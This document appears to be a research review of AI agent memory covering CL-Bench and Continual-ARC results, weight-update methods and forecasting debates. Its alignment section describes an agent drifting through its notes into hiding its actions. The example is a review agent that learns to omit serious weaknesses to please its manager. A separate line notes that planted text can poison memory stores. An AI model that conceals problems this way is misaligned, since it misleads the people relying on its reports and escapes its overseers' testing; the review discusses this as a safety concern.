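| How does the same model do with the full history? | The model may not need the memory system | Mem0 gives no matching run |
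| How much text does the system return? | More text can raise the score regardless of design | About 6,800 tokens per question |
| Which model writes the answers? | A stronger model can add ten points | Not named |
| Who or what grades them? | A lenient grader accepts vague answers | Not named |
| What does it cost to build and search the store? | A small gain may require hours of processing | About 2.6 seconds per question; no cost for building the store |
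| How does it handle changed facts? | An old fact may be the easiest to find | 96.2% on questions about updates; the system keeps both old and new facts |

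## Do agents with memory get better with experience?

Agents with memory get better with experience on some tasks, but the gains are uneven, and memory systems have mostly done no better than keeping the whole history in the context window. The best evidence comes from *Continual Learning Bench*, or CL-Bench (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). It tested 12 combinations of model and memory system on six sequences of related problems, and compared each combination with a version that kept nothing from one problem to the next.

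### What counts as learning

An agent has learned from experience if earlier tasks make it better at later ones than it would have been without them. This definition is stricter than CoALA's, which counts any saved note. But the experience can reach the model in any form, including a note, a search result or a complete transcript. With a complete transcript, the learning is entirely in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by text in the context window.

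Anthropic defines agent memory more narrowly, as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The definition excludes changes to the weights, knowledge gained within a single conversation, and compaction summaries. The leading system on CL-Bench therefore has no memory by Anthropic's definition, because it only keeps its conversation going.

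A rising score does not prove that an agent has learned. Suppose a coding agent fixes 50% of the first ten bugs in a project and 70% of the last ten. The last ten may have been easier. A stateless baseline tests for this by running the same system on the same bugs, with everything it has stored erased after each one. If the baseline also rises from 50% to 70%, the improvement did not come from experience.

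### Six tasks with a hidden structure

Each CL-Bench task is a sequence of problems that share a structure the agent has to discover for itself:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent at the moment |
| Software bugs | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are in two projects |
| Patient survival | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival, across five studies that measure different things |
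| Database questions | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database stores its data |
| Poker | 120 hands | The weaknesses of three computer opponents |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects in three furniture shops |

Asawa and colleagues included a task only if new systems would start well below the maximum score, its problems had something in common, and earlier problems gave useful clues to later ones. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the task was realistic and that experience should help. The software task fits the first rule least well because it uses real bugs from two public projects, tablib and tenacity, which the models may have seen in training.

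Conditions also change partway through a task. In the database task, the data changes. In poker, the agent faces a new opponent, and two of the three opponents later return. In the radio, survival and sales tasks, the facts stay the same but the agent sees a different part of them. An agent therefore has to revise some of what it has learned and keep the rest.

### Gain and normalised gain

For each problem t, the gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it:

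gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The tasks use different units, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r̄(stateful) − r̄(stateless)) / (r_max − r̄(stateless))

Suppose a system's average score is 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1. Memory adds 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so the normalised gain is 25%. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 also gains 0.15, but its normalised gain is 75% because it could gain only 0.20.

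A system that starts from a low baseline can have a high gain and still perform badly. CL-Bench therefore also reports a normalised reward, which compares every system with a fixed reference, GPT-5.4 without carried-over experience. A negative normalised reward means that the system did worse than this reference even with its experience.

### The database task, question by question

The database contains Amazon product reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments, spread over ten tables with deliberately obscure names. Prices for electronics are in cents, while the other two groups use dollars. The agent receives no description of the tables. For each question, it can run up to 15 queries before it answers, and a correct answer earns

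r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

A wrong answer earns nothing.

The eighth question in the paper's example is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. To answer it, the agent needs to know that electronics is group g2, that its reviews are in the table g2_reviews, and that the column vrf marks verified purchases with a 1. An agent that learned this from earlier questions can count the purchases with one query and earn 14/15, or 0.93. An agent without experience earns 0.80 if it needs three queries, and it may count the wrong column and earn zero.

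After question 20, Asawa and colleagues migrate the database to a new format. The migration adds a new price column for electronics, prc_v2, but leaves the old one in place with outdated prices. An agent that relies on its notes can still query the old column and get a plausible but wrong number with no error message. The agent also can't simply switch to every new column, because a new column for verified office purchases is only 70% full.

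An agent earns the maximum reward of 1 only if it answers correctly without any queries, which is rarely possible when the question asks for a count. An agent with a normalised gain of 25% on this task may therefore have learned more than a quarter of what it could have.

### The main results

The systems differ in what they carry forward. Full history keeps the entire conversation in the context window. The notepad holds notes that the model updates at every turn. Mem0 extracts facts and returns the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains its list of short lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that continue one long conversation and compact it when necessary. In the table, the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost is for one run of all six tasks.

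| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.50 |
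| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for some systems but not all. ACE gained less than half as much as full history with the same model and cost more than three times as much. The notepad did worse than full history with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Mem0's gain with GPT-5.4 was almost the same as full history's, and Claude Code's interval overlaps the leader's. The order of the top five could easily change in another set of runs.

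These tasks have at most 120 problems, and most of the histories fit in a modern context window, which also favors full history. Full history would lose this advantage in longer use, and CL-Bench does not show which method would work best once a history no longer fits.

### Where the gains come from

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The rewards that Asawa and colleagues print for each task give these normalised gains:

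| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 6% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −4% | −2% | 0% |

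Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the leading system's total. Without that task, the system's average would fall from 25.4% to 16.3%. In this task, the agent receives only the latest year's records from one shop, but its working folder persists from year to year. By the fourth year, it can have saved records from all three shops and fitted a statistical model to them, whereas the stateless version has only one shop's records for one year. Keeping old data is a real benefit of memory, but it requires little insight.

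Radio monitoring and the database also reward an agent mostly for remembering facts. If a transmitter appeared in an earlier scan and is silent now, the agent only has to keep it on its list. ACE gained nothing here, probably because its design favours general lessons over lists of frequencies. It did better on software bugs, where it earned the highest total reward of any system.

The two tasks where agents learned almost nothing both require finding a pattern that no single observation shows. In poker, the agent has to infer an opponent's strategy from many hands, and luck makes the evidence noisy. In the survival task, it has to combine studies with different variables and biased samples of patients, and it never finds out how accurate its estimates were. Six tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that these agents are better at reusing what they have seen than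 at drawing new conclusions from it.

Memory can also make performance worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds at poker without memory but only 115 with its notepad. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.) One possible cause is that it misapplied notes about one opponent to the next. The same system gained 75% on sales forecasts, so its average of 18.2% is a poor guide to how it performs on individual tasks.

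### Keeping old knowledge and absorbing new

Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, when the agent can rely only on its earlier experience. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, when the agent has also had feedback under the new conditions. They weight each part by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the normalised gain.

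The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted best to it. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came after they saw some problems under the new conditions.

This split is only a rough measure of retention. The first problem of a whole run cannot show retention, because nothing came before it. If the stages listed for each task are the changes that count, only 14 of the 301 problems can show retention. The plasticity part also includes some use of old knowledge. For example, if an agent answers question 35 about the database with a fact it learned at question 3, the calculation counts that as plasticity.

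In the sales task, for example, an agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast almost no growth for the next five years. A year later, it decided this was too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year. The true growth rate was constant, so the agent should have averaged its evidence over the years. In the survival task, an agent with a notepad had studied datasets that included family history and memory test scores. When a later dataset lacked these variables, it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as irrelevant and gave them all the same estimate. It scored 0.005, hardly better than a flat guess. Asawa and colleagues classify this as a failure of plasticity, though it looks more like a failure to use old knowledge.

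### One weak point in the baseline

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every stateful system five times but each stateless baseline only once, because the order of the problems cannot affect an agent that remembers nothing. But a model's answers also vary by chance, and the published margins of error were calculated as if the baseline were exact. GPT-5.4's poker winnings without memory ranged from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds across five harnesses. Some of this range may come from differences in the harnesses' instructions, and the rest is noise.

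The choice of baseline affects the comparison between Mem0 and full history. Mem0's gain looks as large as full history's partly because Mem0 did worse without its memories. Normalised reward, which measures both against the same run of GPT-5.4, is 15.1% for Mem0 and 20.1% for full history, but the intervals for the two rewards overlap, so neither system is clearly better.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reduces this noise by averaging five stateless runs and comparing every method with that average. But if a memory system also comes with better instructions, comparing it with a shared baseline makes the benefit of those instructions look like learning. Running each system's own baseline several times would avoid both problems but take more compute.

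### Newer entries

On 25 November 2026, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* listed the same 12 systems as the paper, with slightly different figures. Claude Code and full history with Sonnet 4.6 tied at a gain of 24.1%, while Mem0 had 22.4% and ACE had 7.7%. The newest model listed was Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, although the same website reported results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on other benchmarks. The leaderboard had no human scores, but Snorkel AI, whose researchers helped build the benchmark, was working on them for some tasks.

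*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reuses the CL-Bench tasks, but adds a seventh, mixes them into one stream and makes them harder. The paper says its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier CL-Bench averages.

### Anthropic's results on the database task

The newest models have public results on only one CL-Bench task. In November 2026, Anthropic tested two of them on the database questions, and IT之家 reports their average scores:

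| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |

The last column assumes a maximum score of 1, as in CL-Bench. If Anthropic also used CL-Bench's scoring rule and the models answered every question correctly, Opus 5.5 averaged about 5.2 queries per question without memory and 2.4 with it.

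It is fairer to compare Anthropic's results with the best published gain on the same task, Claude Code's 44%, than with CL-Bench's 25.4%. The CL-Bench figure is an average of six tasks, including two on which almost no system learned anything, while Anthropic's results come from a task that suits written notes. For example, a note that electronics prices are in cents takes one line and helps with many later questions. The difference from Claude Code's gain is only nine points and could come from the models, the instructions, the memory design or chance, so the results don't show that memory has become twice as effective since CL-Bench. Anthropic also tested its own models and chose which results to publish.

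Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 on this task after learning from experience. If the scoring was the same, Opus 5.5 scored higher with no memory or experience. Better models have therefore probably raised the score on this task more than memory has, though memory still helps.

Newer models also seem to take better notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), an account of the same research, reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses after its mistakes, while Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle of failing, working out why, testing the explanation and saving a rule. For example, an agent that gets a price question wrong might suspect that the prices are in cents, confirm this with a query and record it.

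Opus 5's notes contained past answers and warnings as well as rules. A saved answer helps only with the same or a closely related question, so it is weaker evidence of learning than a rule that applies to new questions. 杨 adds that requiring a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. A correct query is worth saving too, because it shows which tables and columns to use.

### Other tests of learning

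Asawa and colleagues distinguish CL-Bench from two earlier tests, LifelongAgentBench (2025) and SkillLearnBench (2026), which organise their tasks around predefined skills, such as particular operations in the database query language SQL. These tests can show whether an agent reuses a skill. But a strong model already knows SQL from training, so it has less to learn there than in a database with newly renamed columns.

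*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) groups LifelongAgentBench with CL-Bench and a third benchmark, AgentCL. All three give agents sequences of interactive tasks with feedback, which makes it possible to compare an agent that keeps its experience with one that starts afresh each time. The paper also explains why this comparison is not enough to show that a particular memory design works, and recommends two more. Together with the simpler comparison between early and late tasks, they rule out different explanations:

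| Comparison | What it rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks with earlier ones | Very little | The later tasks were easier |
| The same tasks with and without past experience | The model's existing ability and the difficulty of the tasks | Any record of the past would have helped as much |
| A memory system with the full history | More text about the past | The memory system made its inputs shorter and so reduced context rot |
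| A growing memory with a fixed set of documents | Having something to look up | The growing memory contained more relevant facts |

CL-Bench makes the second and third comparisons. The second is good evidence that several systems learn, and the third is the reason to doubt that elaborate memory designs add much. The scores that IT之家 reports for Anthropic allow only the second comparison, so they show that notes helped but not that notes were better than a transcript. None of these results includes the fourth comparison, in which the agent gets a short, accurate description of the database at the start. If that raised the score as much as 20 questions of experience, writing the description would take less work.

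Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests learning with a game that a model plays eight times to learn and then twice for a score. Epoch reports the better of the two scores. That score reflects learning and the skill the model started with, so a model that played equally well the first time could also score high. Epoch has also compared learning models with versions that lacked the experience, but since September 2026 it has analysed those experiments internally instead of publishing them as interactive charts.

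### When the facts reverse

Tests in which nothing changes can make a memory system look better than it is. In the study of changing facts that Bronsdon cites, the agent that only added notes had a gain of −0.10 after the facts reversed, which is a normalised gain of about −14% given a maximum score of 1.

An average over a whole run can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a memory raises the agent's average score by 0.15 on the 20 database questions before the migration and lowers it by 0.10 on the 20 after it. Over all 40 questions the average gain is 0.025, so the memory appears slightly useful, although by the end of the run the agent would do better without it.

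## Can written notes replace changes to the model's weights?

Written notes can replace weight changes for facts and procedures that someone can state, but there is little evidence so far that they can replace training for skills that are hard to put into words. CL-Bench could not settle the question because it ranked only systems with fixed weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared notes and training directly. Good notes let the model solve familiar puzzles with fewer resources, while training also helped with puzzles it had not seen before.

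### Accounting rules and weak arguments

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its accounts, and the company records software that costs less than €5,000 as an expense and more expensive software as an asset. One line in a file is enough to teach the agent this rule. The line takes effect in the next call and is available to every copy of the agent that loads the file. If the company raises the limit to €10,000, someone changes one number. The file can stay on the company's own server, and it still works if the company switches to another model.

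Training the rule into the weights would be slower and less certain. The developer would need examples, a training run and tests to confirm that the new limit had replaced the old one everywhere. If a client later asked the company to delete the client's data, the developer couldn't do it by removing a line, as it could with written notes.

Suppose the same agent reviews investment proposals and has to recognise weak arguments. One proposal predicts national demand from sales in two wealthy towns. A note that says "check whether the sample is representative" adds little, because the model already knows this principle. It is harder to notice that the principle applies when the next proposal has the same flaw in another form, such as a survey that only existing customers answered. Human reviewers learn this by judging hundreds of proposals and finding out which ones failed, and they would struggle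 to write down everything they had learned.

Weights suit this kind of skill because the agent can use it without first working out which note to look for. Training can also draw on far more examples than a context window can hold, and it may produce an ability that covers cases nobody described.

Supporters of notes can reply that a model also learns from examples in its context window. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes a version of this argument to optimists about current training methods, who suggest that if employees need six months to become productive, perhaps six months of work could go into the window. At 150,000 tokens per working day, that would be about 19 million tokens, or 19 times the size of a million-token window, and the agent would still have to cope with context rot.

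*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become more useful as models improve, especially if developers train models to use it. This is plausible, since newer models already take better notes. But training models to use memory also changes their weights, though before deployment rather than during it.

### Moving knowledge into the weights

The usual way to add knowledge to a trained model is fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that teaches one fact can damage unrelated abilities. A common precaution is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

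**Self-distillation** uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the new information c, such as a note or a worked example, in its context window, and the student does not. The student answers a question x, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities for the answer y:

minimise KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, c) )

KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher, with the accounting rule in its window, gives "expense" a probability of 95% for a €3,000 program, and the student gives it 40%. KL is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) = 1.14. Training pushes it towards zero, at which point the student applies the rule without the note.

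Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that self-distillation taught new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The model trains on its own answers, which probably helps because its weights then need to change less. Self-distillation can teach only what the model can already do with the information in its context, so if the model misuses a note, training will make that misuse permanent.

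**Sparse memory fine-tuning** limits forgetting by changing very few weights. It requires a model with a memory layer, which is a large table of trainable slots. Each token uses only a few slots, and training updates only those that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught models new facts by three methods and then retested them on general-knowledge questions. For the same amount of new learning, scores on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on how training is done, although the models were small and most commercial models are not known to have a memory layer.

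SEAL (self-adapting language models) trains a model to write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without the passage in its context window. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits that lead to high scores.

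Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested SEAL with a 7-billion-parameter model. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passages themselves, 46.3% after fine-tuning on material written by GPT-4.1, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on self-edits it had been trained to write. But when the researchers applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually forgot what it had learned from earlier passages.

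**Test-time training** adapts the weights to the problem at hand. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. The system hides one example, trains an adapter to predict it from the others, and repeats this with rotated and recoloured versions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. The system discards the adapter after each puzzle, which preserves the model's earlier abilities but loses what it learned from the puzzle.

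Google's Titans contains a small network that changes its own weights as it processes text, and surprising text changes them more. The largest published version had only 760 million parameters. Every user would also need a separate copy of the changing weights, which makes it harder for a provider to serve many users at once. A successor called Hope updates different layers at different speeds. After learning to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, it kept most of its ability in Manchu, while a model using ordinary in-context learning lost much of it.

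**Cartridges** are a compromise between written notes and changes to the model's weights. A model normally reads a long document into its key-value cache of intermediate results. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) instead trained a much smaller cache for each document. Their program generates conversations about the document and adjusts the cache until the model's predictions match those it makes with the full document in its context window. On long-document tests, the method did as well as loading the whole text and used 38.6 times less memory.

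The model's weights stay frozen, so removing a cartridge restores the original model. A company could store its accounting handbook in a cartridge and delete it when the handbook changes. But nobody can read the handbook's €5,000 limit in the cartridge, and correcting that limit requires more training.

### The same puzzles with notes and with training

Lenton works for Unify, which builds agent systems. Lenton and colleagues gave agents a stream of 200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so agents could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The agents received a label for each rule but not the rule itself.

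For each puzzle, the agent could request up to eight solved examples and submit up to eight answers. Each example and each wrong answer used one point of a 16-point budget, and failing counted as using all 16. An agent that solved the puzzle after two examples and one wrong answer would use 3/16, or 19%, of its budget.

After the stream, the researchers froze each agent and gave it two tests. One had 100 new grids based on the 25 familiar rules, and the other had 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They compared each agent with a stateless baseline and calculated the share of spending that experience had saved:

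S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the average budget used without experience, and U is the average with it.

The main learner was Qwen3.5-9B, running in a harness called prime-agent. In some runs, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote Qwen's notes. In others, Qwen attempted a puzzle, GLM gave its own reply to each situation Qwen reached, and training adjusted the weights in Qwen's adapter to make GLM's replies more likely. This method, called DAgger, teaches a student to recover from its own mistakes, which might never appear in recordings of an expert.

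| What Qwen3.5-9B carried forward | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| GLM's notes and programs, with instructions on using them | 34% | −5% |
| All of GLM's files, always in the window | 64% | 2% |
| A tested program for each rule, run automatically | 65% | 3% |
| An adapter trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

Good notes did as well as training on familiar rules, but only training produced a measurable saving on unfamiliar ones. The trained model solved 49.0% of the puzzles with unfamiliar rules, compared with 19.2% without training. Lorica reports a larger rise, from about 18% to 62%, when one adapter learned from two users with 25 rules each.

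### Why stored rules often went unused

When GLM-5.3 Flash played with its own notes, it wrote down a rule for each of the 25 kinds of puzzle. But the prime-agent harness showed at most six notes at the start of a session and chose them before the puzzle appeared. GLM returned 154 times to a rule it had already written about, and the harness showed the right note only 40 of those times.

GLM used 10.6% of its budget on returning puzzles when the right note appeared and 23.7% when it did not, almost as much as the 24.7% it used with no memory. It could have searched its notes, but it searched or read them on only 43 of the 154 returns.

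This failure comes more from the harness's design than from notes in general. When GLM was explicitly instructed to write a program for each rule, test it, store it, and look for a stored program first, it saved 74% on familiar rules. When it chose what notes to keep, it saved an average of 25% over three runs. Two other harnesses also did badly as shipped but much better with such instructions.

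The harnesses tested compete with Unify's own products, and not all of them ran exactly as their developers intended. For example, some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load. The researchers disclosed this and repeated some runs with the skills installed, which made no clear difference.

Good retrieval alone did not help with unfamiliar rules. All the puzzles draw on a shared set of simple operations, such as moving objects or filling cells, so an agent could in principle save and reuse them. When instructed to build such a library, GLM wrote 75 functions, but only one was used by more than one of its saved programs. The researchers then gave it 131 ready-made functions, but it used them in fewer than one in ten attempts and saved nothing.

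In other settings, notes can help a model solve new puzzles. In *ArcMemo* (2025), a model wrote down general concepts from solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles instead of whole solutions, and its score on other puzzles rose from 55.17 to 59.33. That is about four more solutions on a test of 100 puzzles, which is modest evidence that the failure in Continual-ARC does not apply to notes in general. The failure may have resulted from what those agents wrote and how readily they used it.

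### What the training taught

Part of the trained model's improvement came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen often replied without a readable action, which ended its attempts at about two-thirds of the puzzles on the two tests. With a simple prompt and no harness, it solved about 32% of the unfamiliar puzzles. So of the 30 points that training added, roughly 13 may only have recovered what the untrained model lost by using the harness. The other 17 were a gain over its score without the harness.

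Written advice also produced some of the gain. GLM had read a page of playing rules when it taught Qwen. Showing the same page to untrained Qwen saved 9% of the budget on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 29% for training. One rule was to look at examples before answering, and the share of puzzles that Qwen answered without doing so fell from 35% to 5%.

The adapter also learned from about 240 times as much material as the notes contained. It was trained on 21.3 million tokens of GLM's replies, including its reasoning, while all of GLM's saved files came to about 89,000 tokens. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the amount of material rather than from storing it in weights. However, the ability to absorb that many examples is itself an advantage of training, because 21.3 million tokens would have filled Qwen's context window 162 times and no set of notes could have presented them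 all at once.

Training was expensive for a stream of 200 puzzles. It took 263 GPU-hours, or about $1,180, and GLM's replies cost another $71. It also needed a stronger teacher whose reasoning was available. When Lenton and colleagues tried self-distillation, Qwen often treated the teacher's move as one it had already made, learned this error and played worse than before. Reinforcement learning from wins and losses stalled because Qwen won too rarely.

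Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting of the 25 rules. Each round of training included every earlier puzzle, which is a standard way to prevent forgetting but takes more computation as the history grows. They did not test whether Qwen got worse at other work, such as writing or translation, so the result doesn't show that frequent weight updates are safe for a general-purpose agent.

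It also does not show how much a stronger model would gain. GLM solved 94% of the unfamiliar puzzles with or without notes, and the researchers did not train its weights.

### Reading, correcting and undoing what an agent learned

Text files give developers much finer control than weights. Suppose the accounting agent records a €7,000 program as an asset in May, after the limit has risen to €10,000. If the application keeps a version history, a developer can find the file the agent loaded, see that nobody had updated the limit, and correct that line without affecting anything else.

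Developers can undo weight changes too, but only in larger units. Lenton and colleagues saved every version of the adapter, so they can restore the model from any point in the stream. Restoring last week's adapter, however, also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. To remove one bad lesson, a developer would normally have to find the examples that taught it, train again without them, and test whether the lesson was gone.

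The advantage of notes has limits. A note shows what the agent will read, but you can't tell from it what the agent will do. On 27 of the last 50 puzzles in the stream, Qwen opened a correct program that GLM had saved for it, but it solved only 17 of those 27. Readable notes also help only if someone reads them, which is unlikely once an agent has thousands of files. Anyone who can get text into the store can plant false memories that affect later sessions.

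Deleting a note may not delete all the information in it. If the agent has copied a client's details into a summary or a wiki page, those copies remain after the original file is removed. Recording where each statement came from makes it possible to find them. Weights contain no such record, so a developer who wants one has to store the training data separately.

### How memory changes alignment

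Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that an agent which learns during use can drift from the behaviour its developers tested. It will form harmless beliefs, such as where to file a report, but it could also learn how to hide its actions or form new ideas about what it is. The argument applies to notes as well as weights, since both can change what the agent does in later sessions.

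For example, the agent that reviews investment proposals might record that its manager approves reports faster when they leave out minor weaknesses. The note could be accurate, and each report written according to it might look reasonable. After a year, the agent could be hiding serious problems even though its weights had not changed since it passed its safety tests.

Herd's argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often such drift happens, but it gives a good reason to test an agent together with its accumulated memory, rather than the model alone. A developer can copy a store of notes, run the tests, remove a suspicious entry and run them again. Each update to the weights, however, produces a slightly different model that needs its own tests. In Continual-ARC, the training program ran 177 times during the 200 puzzles and changed the adapter 25 times.

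When one system learns from many users, information from one user could reach another. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem, but their benchmark does not measure it. A company can keep each client's notes in a separate folder and control which ones the agent loads. It could also train a separate adapter for each client, but it would then lose the benefit of learning from several users. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, learning from several users raised the saving on unfamiliar puzzles from 29% to 40%.

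## Does agent memory change forecasts of transformative AI?

Agent memory should change a forecast of transformative AI only if AI must learn on the job to transform the economy and notes can provide enough of that learning. Forecasters disagree about both conditions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks learning on the job is essential and notes can't provide it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks broad training and long inputs may be enough. Evidence from late 2026 offers some support for Amodei's view in AI research. Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed, even though the agents Anthropic describes carry experience between sessions only as text. There is much less evidence about other jobs.

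### Why Patel expects slow progress

Patel (2025) set out his argument in a June 2025 essay, after spending more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy his podcast transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He rated the models' work at about 5 out of 10, but was more bothered that it didn't get better over time. A human editor improves by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience likes. A model could improve within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it didn't retain his preferences for the next session. Summaries helped only a little. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

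He compares using notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each beginner make one attempt, then giving the next beginner written instructions based on what went wrong. However good the instructions become, no student will play well on the first try.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He would bet at even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast some months later that the missing ability was a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

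In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) disputes a claim by researchers at Anthropic that companies could automate most white-collar work within five years, even if AI stopped improving, by collecting training data for each task. He argues that a separate training program for each small task in a job would cost more than it saved. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a standard problem and easy to train for, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many small tasks of this kind. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, which fits his earlier date of 2032.

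In August, Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, repeated his saxophone analogy and applied it directly to agents that write text files from session to session. He also seems to have changed his mind about competition between AI companies. In December he expected that no company would pull far ahead, because rivals would copy each other's methods and the millionth copy of an agent would learn little that was new. By August he expected the company with the best model to extend its lead because its users would teach the model more, but he does not explain why his view changed.

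The saxophone example understates how much notes help a language model, because the students have no musical experience, whereas the model has already trained on text about almost every office job. A clarinettist reading a saxophonist's notes might be a better comparison. She would still play badly at first, but she would need far fewer lessons. The saxophone example is fairer for skills that nobody can put into words. In Continual-ARC, good notes saved as much as training did on familiar puzzles but almost nothing on unfamiliar ones, though the model was small.

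### Amodei's case for reading instead of learning

In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it satisfactorily in 2026.

Amodei gave his reasons in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026. Training already gives models broader knowledge than any person has. They also learn from examples in the context window, and a million tokens is as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He thought these two abilities might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they would bring in trillions of dollars even if gaps remained. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve on-the-job learning within one or two years.

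Patel asked why AI companies pay for models to practice so much in particular programs, such as web browsers and spreadsheets, if models will soon pick up skills on the job. Amodei replied that varied practice should produce general ability, as varied text did for earlier models, and that the purpose is not to cover every skill.

In their most useful exchange, Amodei said that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, because a model that reads the code can learn in minutes what a new employee needs six months to absorb.

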